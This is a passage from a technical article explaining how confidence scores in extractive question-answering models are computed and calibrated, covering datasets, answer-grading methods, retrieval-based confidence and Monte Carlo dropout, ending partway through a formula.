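# Calibration of confidence and uncertainty in extractive question answering

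## Extractive question answering, confidence and calibration

Extractive question answering means answering a question by selecting a span, or stretch of words, from a supplied passage. The positions of its first and last words define the span. The model also produces numerical scores, which developers use to judge how much to trust each answer. Calibration is the agreement between these scores and actual correctness. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers a score of 0.8, about eighty of them should be correct. Scores can be too high or too low, so a system that discards low-scoring answers may keep too many wrong answers or discard correct ones.

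Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, illustrate the task with a short passage that describes precipitation as "any product of the condensation of atmospheric water vapor that falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?", and the correct answer is "gravity". To find it, a reader has to see that "under" here indicates a cause, not a place. The model gets no list of choices, so every unbroken run of words in the passage is a candidate. A passage of n words contains n(n + 1)/2 such runs, so 100 words give 5,050 possible answers.

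### How a model picks a span

Models usually score the start and end of the answer separately to avoid scoring thousands of candidates from scratch. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) described a simple way to do this with the Google language model of the same name, and much of the later work on confidence builds on this method.

BERT reads the question and the passage as one sequence and computes a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, for each token (a word or a fragment of one). Each vector reflects the text on both sides of the token. To adapt the model to question answering, Devlin and colleagues added only two vectors, one for starts and one for ends, and trained them together with the rest of the model on questions with known answers. The dot product of a token's vector with the start vector is the token's start logit, a raw score for the answer beginning there. The dot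 product with the end vector is its end logit, a raw score for the answer ending there.

A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns a list of logits into probabilities that sum to one. With aᵢ for the start logit of word i:

P(answer starts at i) = exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

The same formula applies to the end logits. The example below treats the last five words of the precipitation sentence as if they were the whole passage. The logits are invented, and the probabilities follow from them.

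| Word | Start logit | Start probability | End logit | End probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vapor | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.01 |
| that | −1 | 0.01 | −1 | 0.00 |
| falls | 1 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.01 |
| under | 2 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.01 |
| gravity | 4 | 0.83 | 5 | 0.98 |

The score of a span is its start logit plus its end logit, and the model returns the highest-scoring span whose end does not come before its start. "Gravity" scores 4 + 5 = 9 and wins. "Under gravity" comes next with 2 + 5 = 7. The model is nearly certain where the answer ends and somewhat less certain where it begins, although many readers would accept either version. (How to mark such near-misses, and how to turn two lists of probabilities into one for the span, are matters for the next section.)

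Training raises the probability of the start and end that an annotator marked, but it includes no check that the probabilities match the share of correct answers on new questions, which has to be measured separately. The softmax also keeps only the differences between logits, so adding 10 to every start logit in the table would leave every probability unchanged. A high probability therefore means that an option's logit is far above the others in this passage, which is not direct evidence that the option is a good answer.

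### The main datasets

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, contains 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers read a paragraph, wrote up to five questions that it could answer and highlighted the answers. They therefore knew what the text said before they wrote the questions. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which adds 53,775 questions that the paragraph does not answer. Crowdworkers also wrote these questions, and had to make sure that the paragraph contained a plausible wrong answer of the right type.

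*Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) pairs real Google search queries with whole Wikipedia pages, one per query. Annotators looked for a long answer, typically a paragraph, and then for a short answer inside it. They found a long answer for 49% of the questions and a short or yes/no answer for 36%. Four experts reviewed a sample of the short answers and judged 16% of them wrong. Such labeling errors add some noise to any measurement of calibration on this data.

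QuAC and CoQA, both from 2018, consist of conversations in which a question often makes no sense without the earlier ones. *QuAC* (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018) contains about 98,000 questions. A "student" who sees only the heading of a Wikipedia section and some introductory text asks questions, and a "teacher" answers with spans from the section. Because the student cannot see the section, they cannot borrow its wording or know what it covers. About 20% of the questions have no answer in the section. In a hand-checked sample, more than half asked for something other than a simple fact. Answers average about 15 words, compared with 3 in SQuAD.

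*CoQA* (Reddy, Chen and Manning, 2018) is less strictly extractive. It contains 127,000 questions about passages from seven domains, including children's stories, news and school examinations. The questions come from conversations in which both partners could see the passage. The answerer highlighted a supporting span, then edited it into a natural reply, so about a third of the answers do not appear in the passage, even ignoring punctuation and capitalization. Most of those are "yes" or "no". A model that only selects spans cannot produce them without some extra mechanism, however good its scores are.

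### Confidence, uncertainty, calibration and discrimination

Confidence is a score between 0 and 1 that people read as the probability that the chosen answer is correct. The simplest version is the probability the model assigns to its top answer, which Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) call MaxProb in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. Uncertainty is a score that rises with the spread of the model's predictions. In *Realistic Conversational Question Answering with Answer Selection based on Calibrated Confidence*, Jeong, Baek and colleagues (2023) compute it by running the model repeatedly with random units switched off. The two scores often move in opposite directions, but confidence depends only on the top answer's probability, while uncertainty also depends on how the remaining probability is spread across the other answers.

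Perfect calibration of confidence has an exact definition. For every value p between 0 and 1,

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p

Jeong and colleagues define a corresponding condition for uncertainty, in which the share of wrong answers at each level of uncertainty equals that level. Both conditions apply to groups of answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong and cannot show that a confidence of 0.7 was mistaken.

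Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct answers above wrong ones, whatever its absolute values. A calibrated score does not necessarily discriminate well. Suppose two models each answer five questions and get the first three right.

| Answer | Correct? | Confidence, model A | Confidence, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | yes | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 3 | yes | 0.60 | 0.40 |
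| 4 | no | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 5 | no | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated on this set because it gives all five answers a score of 0.60 and three of them (60%) are correct. However, its score cannot help choose among the answers, since any threshold keeps all five or none. Model B is badly calibrated, since the answers it scores at 0.40 are always right and those at 0.30 are always wrong. It still ranks the answers perfectly, so a threshold of 0.35 keeps all the correct answers and removes all the wrong ones.

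Whether ranking or calibration matters more depends on how the score is used. A developer with a few hundred answers already marked right or wrong can look for the threshold that best separates them, which depends only on the ranking. Squaring every confidence would lower all the numbers without changing the ranking. But a developer who sets the threshold at 0.5, assuming it means "more likely right than wrong", would reject all three of model B's correct answers. Calibration also matters when a person reads the number itself or another program combines it with the harm a mistake would cause.

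Calibration matters in practice because a wrong prediction can do much more harm than no prediction. Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021) make this point in *Knowing More About Questions Can Help*, comparing a missed diagnosis with the price of asking a human expert. A system may show an answer when its confidence is high and withhold it otherwise. In a conversation, a model's earlier answers also become part of the input for the next question, so one mistake can lead to others. Jeong and colleagues therefore remove doubtful answers from the conversation's history, but they warn that this can remove valid answers when the scores are poorly calibrated.

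### Where span-picking models remain in use

Most experiments on the calibration of extractive models date from 2019 to 2023, and most question answering has since moved to generative models, which write their answers. Extractive datasets have also been adapted for generative models. The benchmark *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reused QuAC but asked for free-form replies, and it counted phrases such as "Not enough information" as valid when a question had no answer. In medicine, *A Study of Large Language Models for Patient Information Extraction* (2025) compared BERT-type and generative models at extracting facts from clinical notes, and favoured generative models fine-tuned with little compute.

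Smaller BERT-type models are still used where size, cost or exact wording matters. *LettuceDetect* (2025), a tool for catching unsupported statements in generated answers, says such models remain widely used because they are much smaller and need fewer resources to run. *Clinical ModernBERT* (2025) applies an updated BERT design to retrieving clinical information and extracting medical entities and relations. Commercial search uses these models too. Microsoft's *Return a semantic answer in Azure AI Search* describes a reading-comprehension model that extracts answers word for word from a customer's own documents, and Microsoft's *Semantic ranking in Azure AI Search* notes that the service returns no answer if the results contain no answer-like text.

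The most direct recent case for extraction is *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026), which presents a search tool for research papers in computational linguistics. The tool returns only verbatim spans so that it cannot invent facts. Its model, tiny by current standards at 150 million parameters, scored 53.6 on a measure of word overlap with human highlighting, against 48.7 for the best large language model tested. The size of the lead is uncertain because the test set is small, with 20 queries paired with 100 pieces of text. The small model also learned from examples labelled by a larger generative model. Unlike BERT's original design, it judges whether each word belongs to the evidence, which allows several separate spans. Its scores are probabilities for single words, and a developer would have to combine them to estimate how likely a whole span is to be correct.

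### Wrong answers, missing answers and unfamiliar questions

A low confidence score can mean that the model is about to give a wrong answer, that the passage contains no answer, or that the question and passage are unlike anything in the training data. People often treat these cases as one, but Kamath and colleagues separate them and show experimentally that a method that detects one can do poorly on another.

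A model trained only on answerable questions has to return some span even when the passage doesn't contain the answer, because its softmax distributes all the probability among the words in the passage. For example, one SQuAD 2.0 paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty that banned the hunting of certain whales, and the question asks for the treaty's name, which the paragraph never gives. The paragraph does contain the phrase "Bald Eagle Protection Act", which looks like the name of a legal document. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that roughly half of models' wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched decoy phrases like this one.

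The usual remedy is to make "no answer" one of the options. Devlin and colleagues represent it with a special marker at the start of the input. The marker gets a start logit and an end logit like any word, and the model returns a span only if the span's score beats the marker's by a margin chosen on development data. This helps the model to recognise that an answer is missing, but not why. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) examined 800 unanswerable questions in six languages and found causes that included failure to retrieve the right article, false premises, and questions too vague to interpret. A better search could repair some of these failures but not others.

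A model's ordinary confidence is a poor way to detect unanswerable questions. Kamath and colleagues classified a SQuAD 2.0 question as unanswerable whenever MaxProb fell below a threshold. Even with the best threshold, the system was right on only 53.1% of questions, compared with 48.9% for calling every question unanswerable. Training on unanswerable questions also did not help a model rank its own correct answers above its errors. On a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar data, a model trained on SQuAD 2.0 did this no better than one trained on the original SQuAD.

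Unfamiliar questions also need their own treatment, because a model may well answer them correctly, and a system that rejected them all would lose those correct answers. Kamath and colleagues trained BERT on SQuAD, and it gave exactly the right answer to 81% of SQuAD test questions. It did so for between 40% and 48% of questions on four other datasets, including Natural Questions, and for 18% on a fifth, built from web search snippets.

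Keeping them is risky too, because the same confidence score can correspond to different accuracy on different datasets. At a MaxProb of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD questions and about 45% of the time on questions from the other datasets. The scores may still rank answers fairly well within either group. But when users ask both kinds of question, a threshold of 0.6 treats all answers at that score the same, even though about 20% of the SQuAD answers and 55% of the others are wrong.

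## Marking answers right or wrong and computing a confidence

To measure calibration, a developer needs a label (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and a confidence for every answer. There are several ways to produce each, and switching between them can make the same model look overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. In the precipitation example, "gravity" is the reference answer, the one an annotator highlighted. The marking rule determines whether "under gravity" is also correct, and the model's confidence in "gravity" is 81% or 98% depending on which of its probabilities the developer reads.

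### Exact match and F1

Under exact match, an answer is correct if its text is the same as a reference answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the" in the comparison, so "the monsoon trough" matches "monsoon trough". However, "under gravity" does not match "gravity".

Token-level F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the share of the predicted words that appear in the reference, recall is the share of the reference words that appear in the prediction, and

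F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the model answers "monsoon trough" and the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough". Without the article, the reference has four words, including both predicted words, so precision is 2/2 = 1, recall is 2/4 = 0.5, and F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.67. Exact match scores this answer 0. Two people gave these answers to the same SQuAD question. Most disagreements between annotators were of this kind, which is why people scored only 77.0% on exact match but 86.8% on F1. However, F1 measures word overlap, not meaning, so "under gravity" and "not gravity" both score 0.67 against the reference "gravity".

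Measuring calibration requires right-or-wrong labels, so a developer who uses F1 usually picks a cutoff above which an answer counts as correct. There is no standard cutoff. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists recent studies whose cutoffs for F1 and similar measures of word overlap range from 0.1 to 1.0. The answer "Monsoon trough" would count as correct at a cutoff of 0.5 but wrong at 0.7.

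### Several reference answers

The number of reference answers also affects measured calibration. SQuAD's development and test questions have at least three each, and a predicted answer needs to match only one, while training uses a single answer per question. Kamath and colleagues found that this difference explained why BERT looked underconfident on SQuAD, where it was right about 80% of the time at a confidence of 0.6. When they accepted only one reference answer, the underconfidence disappeared, with the same model and scores. BERT stayed overconfident on the unfamiliar datasets.

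The result suggests that the model's probability was a good estimate of the chance of matching one annotator's answer, which is lower than the chance of giving an acceptable answer. It does not mean that using one reference answer is better. Kamath and colleagues kept several in their main experiments because a passage often contains several equally correct spans.

Missing reference answers have the opposite effect and make a model look overconfident. For each dataset they examined, Kamath and colleagues took the 1,000 most overconfident answers that failed exact match and read a sample of 100. The confidence came from a calibrator, a small second model trained to predict whether the first model's answer is correct. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, 62% of the sampled errors were valid alternative answers or slightly different spans that should have counted as correct. On HotpotQA,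 whose questions require combining facts, the figure was 34%. These percentages do not apply to wrong answers in general, but a developer investigating overconfidence would probably start with these errors.

### Judging answers by meaning

A person or a language model can instead decide whether an answer means the same as the reference. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, tested language-model judges on four reading-comprehension datasets. They labelled 1,288 answers from eight language models by hand and measured how strongly each automatic method correlated with their labels (1 would be perfect agreement). Exact match reached 0.22, F1 with a cutoff of 0.5 reached 0.40, and the best language-model judge reached 0.85. Lowering the F1 cutoff to 0.3 raised its correlation only to 0.45, and raising the cutoff to 0.8 reduced it to 0.24. The judge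 was good at marking numbers but weaker on job titles.

These figures probably overstate how poorly exact match works for models that pick spans, because the eight models wrote their own answers and often added words, such as "38 years" where the reference was "38".

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) separated the two kinds of grading error. The study used 384 answers from five systems to questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. People had checked these answers for factual correctness. Each grader scored each answer between 0 and 1. A perfect grader would have zeros in both columns of the table.

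| Grader | Average score given to wrong answers | Average score lost by correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Token F1 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| Answer contains a reference | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| BEM, a small model trained to compare answers | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Language-model judge, right or wrong | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| FactForm, a judge with retrieved facts | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Most of these answers came from chatbots and were full sentences, which exact match almost always marks wrong. The judge in the fifth row was given only the question, the answer and the list of references, so it tended to reject correct answers missing from the list. Feng and colleagues designed FactForm, which also receives facts from Wikipedia, found using only the question.

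Ho and colleagues, by contrast, got their best results from judges that did not see the passage. But they had first removed 39 of their 200 sampled questions because the reference answer was wrong, which is where extra evidence should help most. A simple judge may therefore be enough when the reference answers are clean, but if they are incomplete or wrong, the judge should have something else to check against.

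### How the labels change measured calibration

Suppose a model gives ten answers a confidence of 0.8 and eight of them are correct. If two of the correct answers fail exact match, measured accuracy is 0.6 and the model looks overconfident by 0.2. Lowering the model's confidence to fit these labels then makes its calibration worse.

Feng and colleagues showed this with two generative models that produced an answer and a stated confidence for each question. They used exact-match labels to fit several adjustments to the stated confidence and choose the best one. They then compared the chosen adjustments with the original confidence on 141 new answers, using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and label. The adjustments improved the score by 0.239 under exact-match labels but worsened it by 0.103 when people labelled the same answers.

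For example, one correct answer had an original confidence of 1.00 and an adjusted confidence of 0.72. With the right label, 1, the squared errors are 0 and 0.08, so the original confidence is better. Exact match gave the label 0, which makes the squared errors 1.00 and 0.52, so the adjusted confidence looks better. In general, a wrong label shifts the gap between the squared errors by twice the gap between the confidences, here 2 × 0.28 = 0.56. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones, so every labelling error favoured lower confidence, whereas errors in both directions would have partly cancelled.

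In this test, with a threshold of 0.8, the adjusted scores kept 57.4 fewer correct answers per 100 and removed only 7.8 more wrong ones. Repeating the test on new questions gave a much smaller difference, 0.017 instead of 0.103, with an uncertainty range that included zero. The direction of the bias follows from the arithmetic, but its usual size remains unclear.

Collecting more answers does not generally remove the bias, and neither does a majority vote among several unreliable annotators, as Hanada and Futami (2026) point out in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*. They correct for it instead. Let a be the chance that the grader marks a wrong answer as correct, and b the chance that it marks a correct answer as correct. Then, at any level of confidence,

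true accuracy = (share marked correct − a) / (b − a)

In the test by Feng and colleagues, a was 0 and b was 67/115, or 0.58. If exact match accepts half the answers at a given confidence, the formula gives a true accuracy of 0.50 / 0.58 = 0.86. A developer can estimate a and b by having people label a sample of the graded answers, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for language-model judges.

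The formula assumes that the grader's error rates are the same at every level of confidence. This may not hold for exact match, because a question whose answer can be worded in many acceptable ways could both lower the model's confidence and make a mismatch with the reference more likely.

Correcting labels does not always change the measured calibration. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a check of 500 answers graded by a language model. Of these, 286 exactly matched a reference answer or a listed alternative. People reviewed the other 214 and corrected two grades, which left the expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) the same for all three confidence scores in the study. A developer can therefore check a few hundred answers by hand to see whether the labels are a serious problem before spending time correcting for them.

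### Answer length and the ranking of scores

Label errors also affect discrimination. Its usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5. If each label is wrong with probability p, purely at random, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* that

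measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

With 10% of labels wrong, true values of 0.80 and 0.70 are measured as 0.74 and 0.66, which lowers both scores but keeps their order.

Errors in marking that depend on the answer can change how uncertainty scores rank against each other. Santilli and colleagues identified answer length as one cause. Many uncertainty scores for generative models multiply the probabilities of all the words in an answer, so longer answers look more uncertain. Word-overlap measures also tend to penalise longer answers, because the extra words lower precision. A correct long answer can therefore look both uncertain and wrong, which makes the uncertainty score seem better than it is. When Santilli and colleagues used length itself as an uncertainty score, it did well with overlap-based labels but came last with labels from language-model judges.

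*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured how much the choice of labeling method can affect results. For answers by the model Mistral to Natural Questions, the AUROC of one common score fell from 0.852 to 0.584 when the labels came from a language-model judge instead of ROUGE, a measure of word overlap. On SQuAD questions, asked without their passages, the same score was close to chance under either label, at 0.516 and 0.500. For another model, Llama, it fell only from 0.703 to 0.687.

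This problem should affect span-picking models less. A span's probability depends on one start and one end, so it does not automatically shrink as the span gets longer. F1 still penalises extra words, though. A developer can check whether confidence varies with span length by comparing the two among answers that people have marked correct.

Researchers can also make a method look better by choosing a favourable label. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that one score ranked among the top three in 12.5% of their tests with a panel of judges, but in 44.4% when they picked the most favourable label each time. They recommend calculating the result separately for each of several judges and averaging. Using four judges instead of one roughly halved the random variation in the result.

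### Which probability to report

Even after each answer is marked right or wrong, its confidence can be computed from the same logits in different ways. The simplest is to use the probability of the top start or the top end alone, but each covers only one boundary of the span. Multiplying the two probabilities covers both boundaries, and for "gravity", with a start probability of 0.83 and an end probability of 0.98, the product is 0.81.

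The product has a drawback: it spreads probability over every combination of a start and an end, including those in which the end comes first. A softmax over a list of candidate spans avoids this. With sₖ for the score of span k (start logit plus end logit),

P(span k) = exp(sₖ) / Σₘ exp(sₘ)

where the sum runs over the spans on the list. Kamath and colleagues compute MaxProb over all spans in the passage. Other systems list only the best few, or exclude spans above a certain length.

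The differences are small for "gravity" because one answer scores well above the rest. They are larger when two answers far apart in the passage have similar scores. Suppose a passage mentions 1912 near the beginning and 1914 near the end. The model gives both dates the same high start and end logits, and all other words have negligible probability.

| Confidence in the top answer | "gravity" | "1912" or "1914" |
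|---|---|---|
| Top start probability | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Top end probability | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Product of start and end | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Softmax over all valid spans | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| Softmax over the two best short spans | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The product gives each date only 0.25. The impossible span that starts at 1914 and ends at 1912 also gets 0.25, as does the long stretch of text from 1912 to 1914. Excluding the impossible span raises each date to 0.33, and a length limit that also excludes the long stretch raises each to 0.50.

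Confidence also depends on the length of the candidate list. In a softmax over n candidates, the top answer always gets a probability of at least 1/n, which is 0.50 for a list of two. Adding candidates can only lower its probability. A threshold chosen for one of these methods therefore may not work for another. None of them is correct by definition, so a developer has to test whichever one the system uses.

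Another option is to add up the probabilities of spans that mean the same thing. Combining "gravity" and "under gravity" would give 0.94. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) does something similar for generative models, grouping answers by meaning and evaluating confidence and correctness for the whole group. The confidence and the label then both refer to the answer's meaning. Without this grouping, the confidence refers to one exact span even when the label judges its meaning.

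Generative models also lack a single natural probability for an answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The average probability of the answer's words was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that originally produced the answer. The ranking of the answers by score also changed, so rescaling the scores could not have removed the difference.

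### Systems that first retrieve passages

Many question-answering systems are given a question but no passage. A retriever finds passages in a large collection such as Wikipedia, and a reader then picks a span from them. The answer can be wrong because the retriever found the wrong passage or because the reader chose the wrong span, and a confidence can account for one or both risks.

Si, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Calibration for Question Answering*, a paper later published as *Re-Examining Calibration*, compared two formulas. Their reader, based on BERT, produces a passage logit as well as start and end logits. The joint method takes the ten best spans from each of ten passages and applies a softmax to all 100:

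joint confidence = softmax over 100 spans of (passage logit + start logit + end logit)

The pipeline method first chooses the passage with the highest passage logit and then considers only its ten best spans:

pipeline confidence = softmax over 10 spans of (start logit + end logit)

A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. Passage A has a passage logit of 2 and passage B has a passage logit of 1. In each passage, the two best spans score 9 and 6. Both methods choose the best span in passage A. The pipeline method compares only the 9 and 6 from passage A and gives the span a confidence of 0.95. The joint method adds the passage logits to the span scores, compares the totals of 11, 8, 10 and 7, and gives the span a confidence of 0.70, because the best span in passage B has a total close to its own. The pipeline confidence measures only how likely the span is if passage A is the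 right place to look.

On Natural Questions, the ECE before any correction was 27.09 percentage points for the joint method and 48.18 for the pipeline method. Exact-match accuracy was almost the same, at 32.85% and 34.07%. The published figures imply an average confidence of about 60% for the joint method and 82% for the pipeline method. Some of this overconfidence may come from correct answers that failed exact match, but this affects both methods and is unlikely to explain much of the difference between them. The joint method also had the lower ECE on the other three datasets Si and colleagues tested.

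Its advantage mostly disappeared after temperature scaling, which rescales the logits by a single fitted number. The errors on Natural Questions fell to 4.04 for the joint method and 2.69 for the pipeline method. The choice of formula therefore matters most when a developer uses the raw scores.

Dhuliawala, Adolphs and colleagues (2022), in *Calibration of Machine Reading Systems at Scale*, adjusted the retriever and the reader together. They treat the probability of an answer as a sum over possible sets of retrieved passages:

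P(answer) = Σ P(passages) × P(answer given those passages)

The retriever supplies the first factor and the reader supplies the second. Each has its own temperature, and the joint method chooses both temperatures to make the final answer probabilities fit the correct answers as well as possible. Ordinary gradient-based fitting cannot handle the selection of the top passages, because each passage is either selected or not. During fitting, Dhuliawala and colleagues replace this selection with a form of random sampling that gradients can pass through.

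Their extractive system, also tested on Natural Questions, had an ECE of 37.1 percentage points before correction. Adjusting only the reader reduced it to 8.56, adjusting the reader and retriever separately gave 10.32, and adjusting them together gave 2.94. They suggest that the reader is overconfident because it is trained only on passages that contain the answer, so it doesn't learn to handle irrelevant ones. Adjusting the retriever separately may fail because its labels are unreliable. A passage counts as relevant if it contains the answer's text, even if it doesn't help answer the question. For a question about who won a World Cup, with the answer "England", a passage about England hosting the tournament would count as relevant.

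How much joint adjustment helps depends on the method. When Dhuliawala and colleagues replaced the temperatures with a set of decision trees that predicts whether an answer is correct, using the reader alone gave an ECE of 4.68. Adding the retriever reduced it to 2.96, a much smaller gain than with temperature scaling.

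## Computing uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout

The confidence scores described so far come from a single run of the model. A second run on the same question and passage would give exactly the same numbers, so these scores cannot show whether a slightly different model would have agreed. Monte Carlo dropout makes random changes to the model, runs it several times and measures how much the predictions vary. ("Monte Carlo" is a general name for estimating a quantity by random sampling.)

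### Dropout in training

Developers first used dropout to reduce overfitting, where a model fits its training examples closely but does badly on new ones. A neural network has layers of units that each compute a number and pass it on. During training, dropout sets each unit's output to zero with a fixed probability, called the dropout rate. At a rate of 0.1, about a tenth of the units are off at any moment. The set of dropped units changes for every example and every pass through the network, as Gal and Ghahramani (2015) explain in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*.

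Training software often divides the remaining outputs by 1 minus the dropout rate, which keeps each unit's average output the same. For example, at a rate of 0.1, a unit with an output of 0.9 passes on 1.0 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.9. After training, developers normally turn dropout off. All the units then take part in every prediction, and predictions for the same input stop varying.

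### The procedure

Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on after training. For an extractive model, the steps are:

1. Run the model N times on the same question and passage, with a new random selection of units switched off each time.
2. In each run, turn the logits into probabilities over the same list of candidate spans.
3. Average each span's probability over the N runs.
4. Choose the span with the highest average probability.
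5. Compute a score from the averaged probabilities or from the differences between runs.

The model itself does not change, so the method works with any existing model whose developers trained it with dropout.

The order of steps 2 and 3 matters. Suppose half the runs give "1912" a probability of 1 and the other half give "1914" a probability of 1. Averaging the span probabilities gives each date 0.50. Averaging the start and end probabilities separately and then multiplying them gives each date 0.25, as in the earlier example with these dates. The list of candidate spans also has to stay the same across runs. If each run keeps only its own best spans, some spans will have no probability in some runs, and the average will be wrong.

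The averaged answer can differ from the answer the model gives with dropout off. *Assessing Reliability of BERT-Based Models on Question Answering Tasks* (2026) suggests that this is not a large problem. It reports correlations of about 0.86 to 0.90 between predictions with and without dropout for BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on SQuAD and QuAC. However, these correlations measure only stability, so they can be high even when a model consistently gives the same wrong answers.

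### Four scores

Let pₙ(c) be the probability of candidate c in run n, p̄(c) its average over the runs, and a the chosen answer. H is the entropy of a distribution, a measure of how widely it spreads over the candidates:

H(p) = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where the sum runs over all the candidates. Developers commonly use four scores:

- Mean probability: p̄(a) = (1/N) Σₙ pₙ(a)
- Variance: (1/N) Σₙ (pₙ(a) − p̄(a))²
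- Predictive entropy: H(p̄)
- Mutual information: H(p̄) − (1/N) Σₙ H(pₙ)

The mean probability measures confidence, so higher is better, while the other three scores measure uncertainty. Predictive entropy is 0 when one candidate has all the probability, and its maximum is log C, when C candidates are equally likely. Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2020) divide the entropy by log C to get a score between 0 and 1. Mutual information is the entropy of the averaged distribution minus the average entropy of the individual runs, so it is above 0 only if the runs differ.

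The table compares three invented answers, each with three runs. Each passage has nine candidate spans, and the eight the model did not choose share the remaining probability equally. The logarithms are natural.

| Probability of the chosen answer in each run | Mean | Variance | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 1.50 | 0.14 |
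| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 2.16 | 0.00 |

The first two answers have the same mean and predictive entropy, but the second has higher variance and mutual information because the runs disagreed about it. The second answer's probabilities differ from their mean by 0.3, 0 and 0.3, so the variance is (0.09 + 0 + 0.09)/3 = 0.06.

The third answer also has zero variance, although the model gives it a probability of only 0.2. Low variance means the runs agree, not that the answer is likely to be correct. A system that kept every answer with low variance would keep this one, even though it has the lowest mean probability and the highest predictive entropy of the three.

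The variance also depends only on the probability of the chosen answer. Suppose that answer gets a probability of 0.5 in all three runs, and a different rival gets the other 0.5 each time. The variance is 0, but the mutual information is 0.55 because the rival changes from run to run.

Researchers often use these scores to separate aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguous questions, from epistemic uncertainty, which arises when the model has seen too few similar examples. More training data would reduce only the epistemic part. The average entropy of the single runs is supposed to measure aleatoric uncertainty, and the mutual information is supposed to measure epistemic uncertainty. These two scores add up to the predictive entropy. This separation works only if switching units off at random produces the kind of disagreement that a lack of data should produce.

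### The Bayesian interpretation

Gal and Ghahramani gave a theoretical reason to expect that it does. Ordinary training produces one set of weights, the numbers that determine what a network computes. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over all possible sets of weights. Sets that fit the training data well get more probability, and the resulting distribution is called the posterior. To make a prediction, the network averages over it:

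P(answer | question, data) = ∫ P(answer | question, w) P(w | data) dw

where w is a set of weights. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network. A common approximation, variational inference, starts with a simpler family of distributions and finds the member closest to the posterior.

Dropout fits this description because switching off a unit has the same effect as setting its outgoing weights to zero, so each random selection of units gives a different set of weights. Gal and Ghahramani showed that the usual dropout training objective, which combines prediction error with a penalty on large weights, approximately matches the objective of variational inference for a deep Gaussian process. (A Gaussian process assigns probabilities to whole functions, and a deep one stacks several of them.) Under this interpretation, each run with dropout samples weights from an approximate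 posterior, and averaging N runs approximates the integral.

Their experiments gave the idea some support. They trained networks on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and tested them on dates far outside the measured period. With dropout off, a network confidently predicted a value that made no sense. Turning dropout on didn't correct the average prediction, but the predictions varied more between runs as the distance from the data grew. This depended on the type of unit in the network, and with another common type the spread levelled off.

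A second experiment used twelve images of the digit 1, each rotated further than the last. The model classified two of them as a 5, and its probabilities for those two images varied widely over 100 runs.

### Objections to the Bayesian interpretation

A Bayesian model should become more certain as evidence accumulates. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that dropout does not guarantee this. Repeating every training example a thousand times does not change the average error that training minimises, so the best weights and the spread of the predictions stay the same. They call the case "somewhat contrived", but it shows that the dropout rate does not depend on the data. The proof keeps the penalty on large weights fixed, whereas in Gal and Ghahramani's derivation the penalty shrinks as the dataset grows. Following the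 derivation strictly would produce a different network, but the dropout rate would still not depend on the amount of data.

Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, worked out the spread exactly for a very simple network, which adds up K weights and switches each one off with probability r. If the training targets have an average of ȳ, the variance of the trained network's output is

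K r (1 − r) ȳ² / (K − K r + r)²

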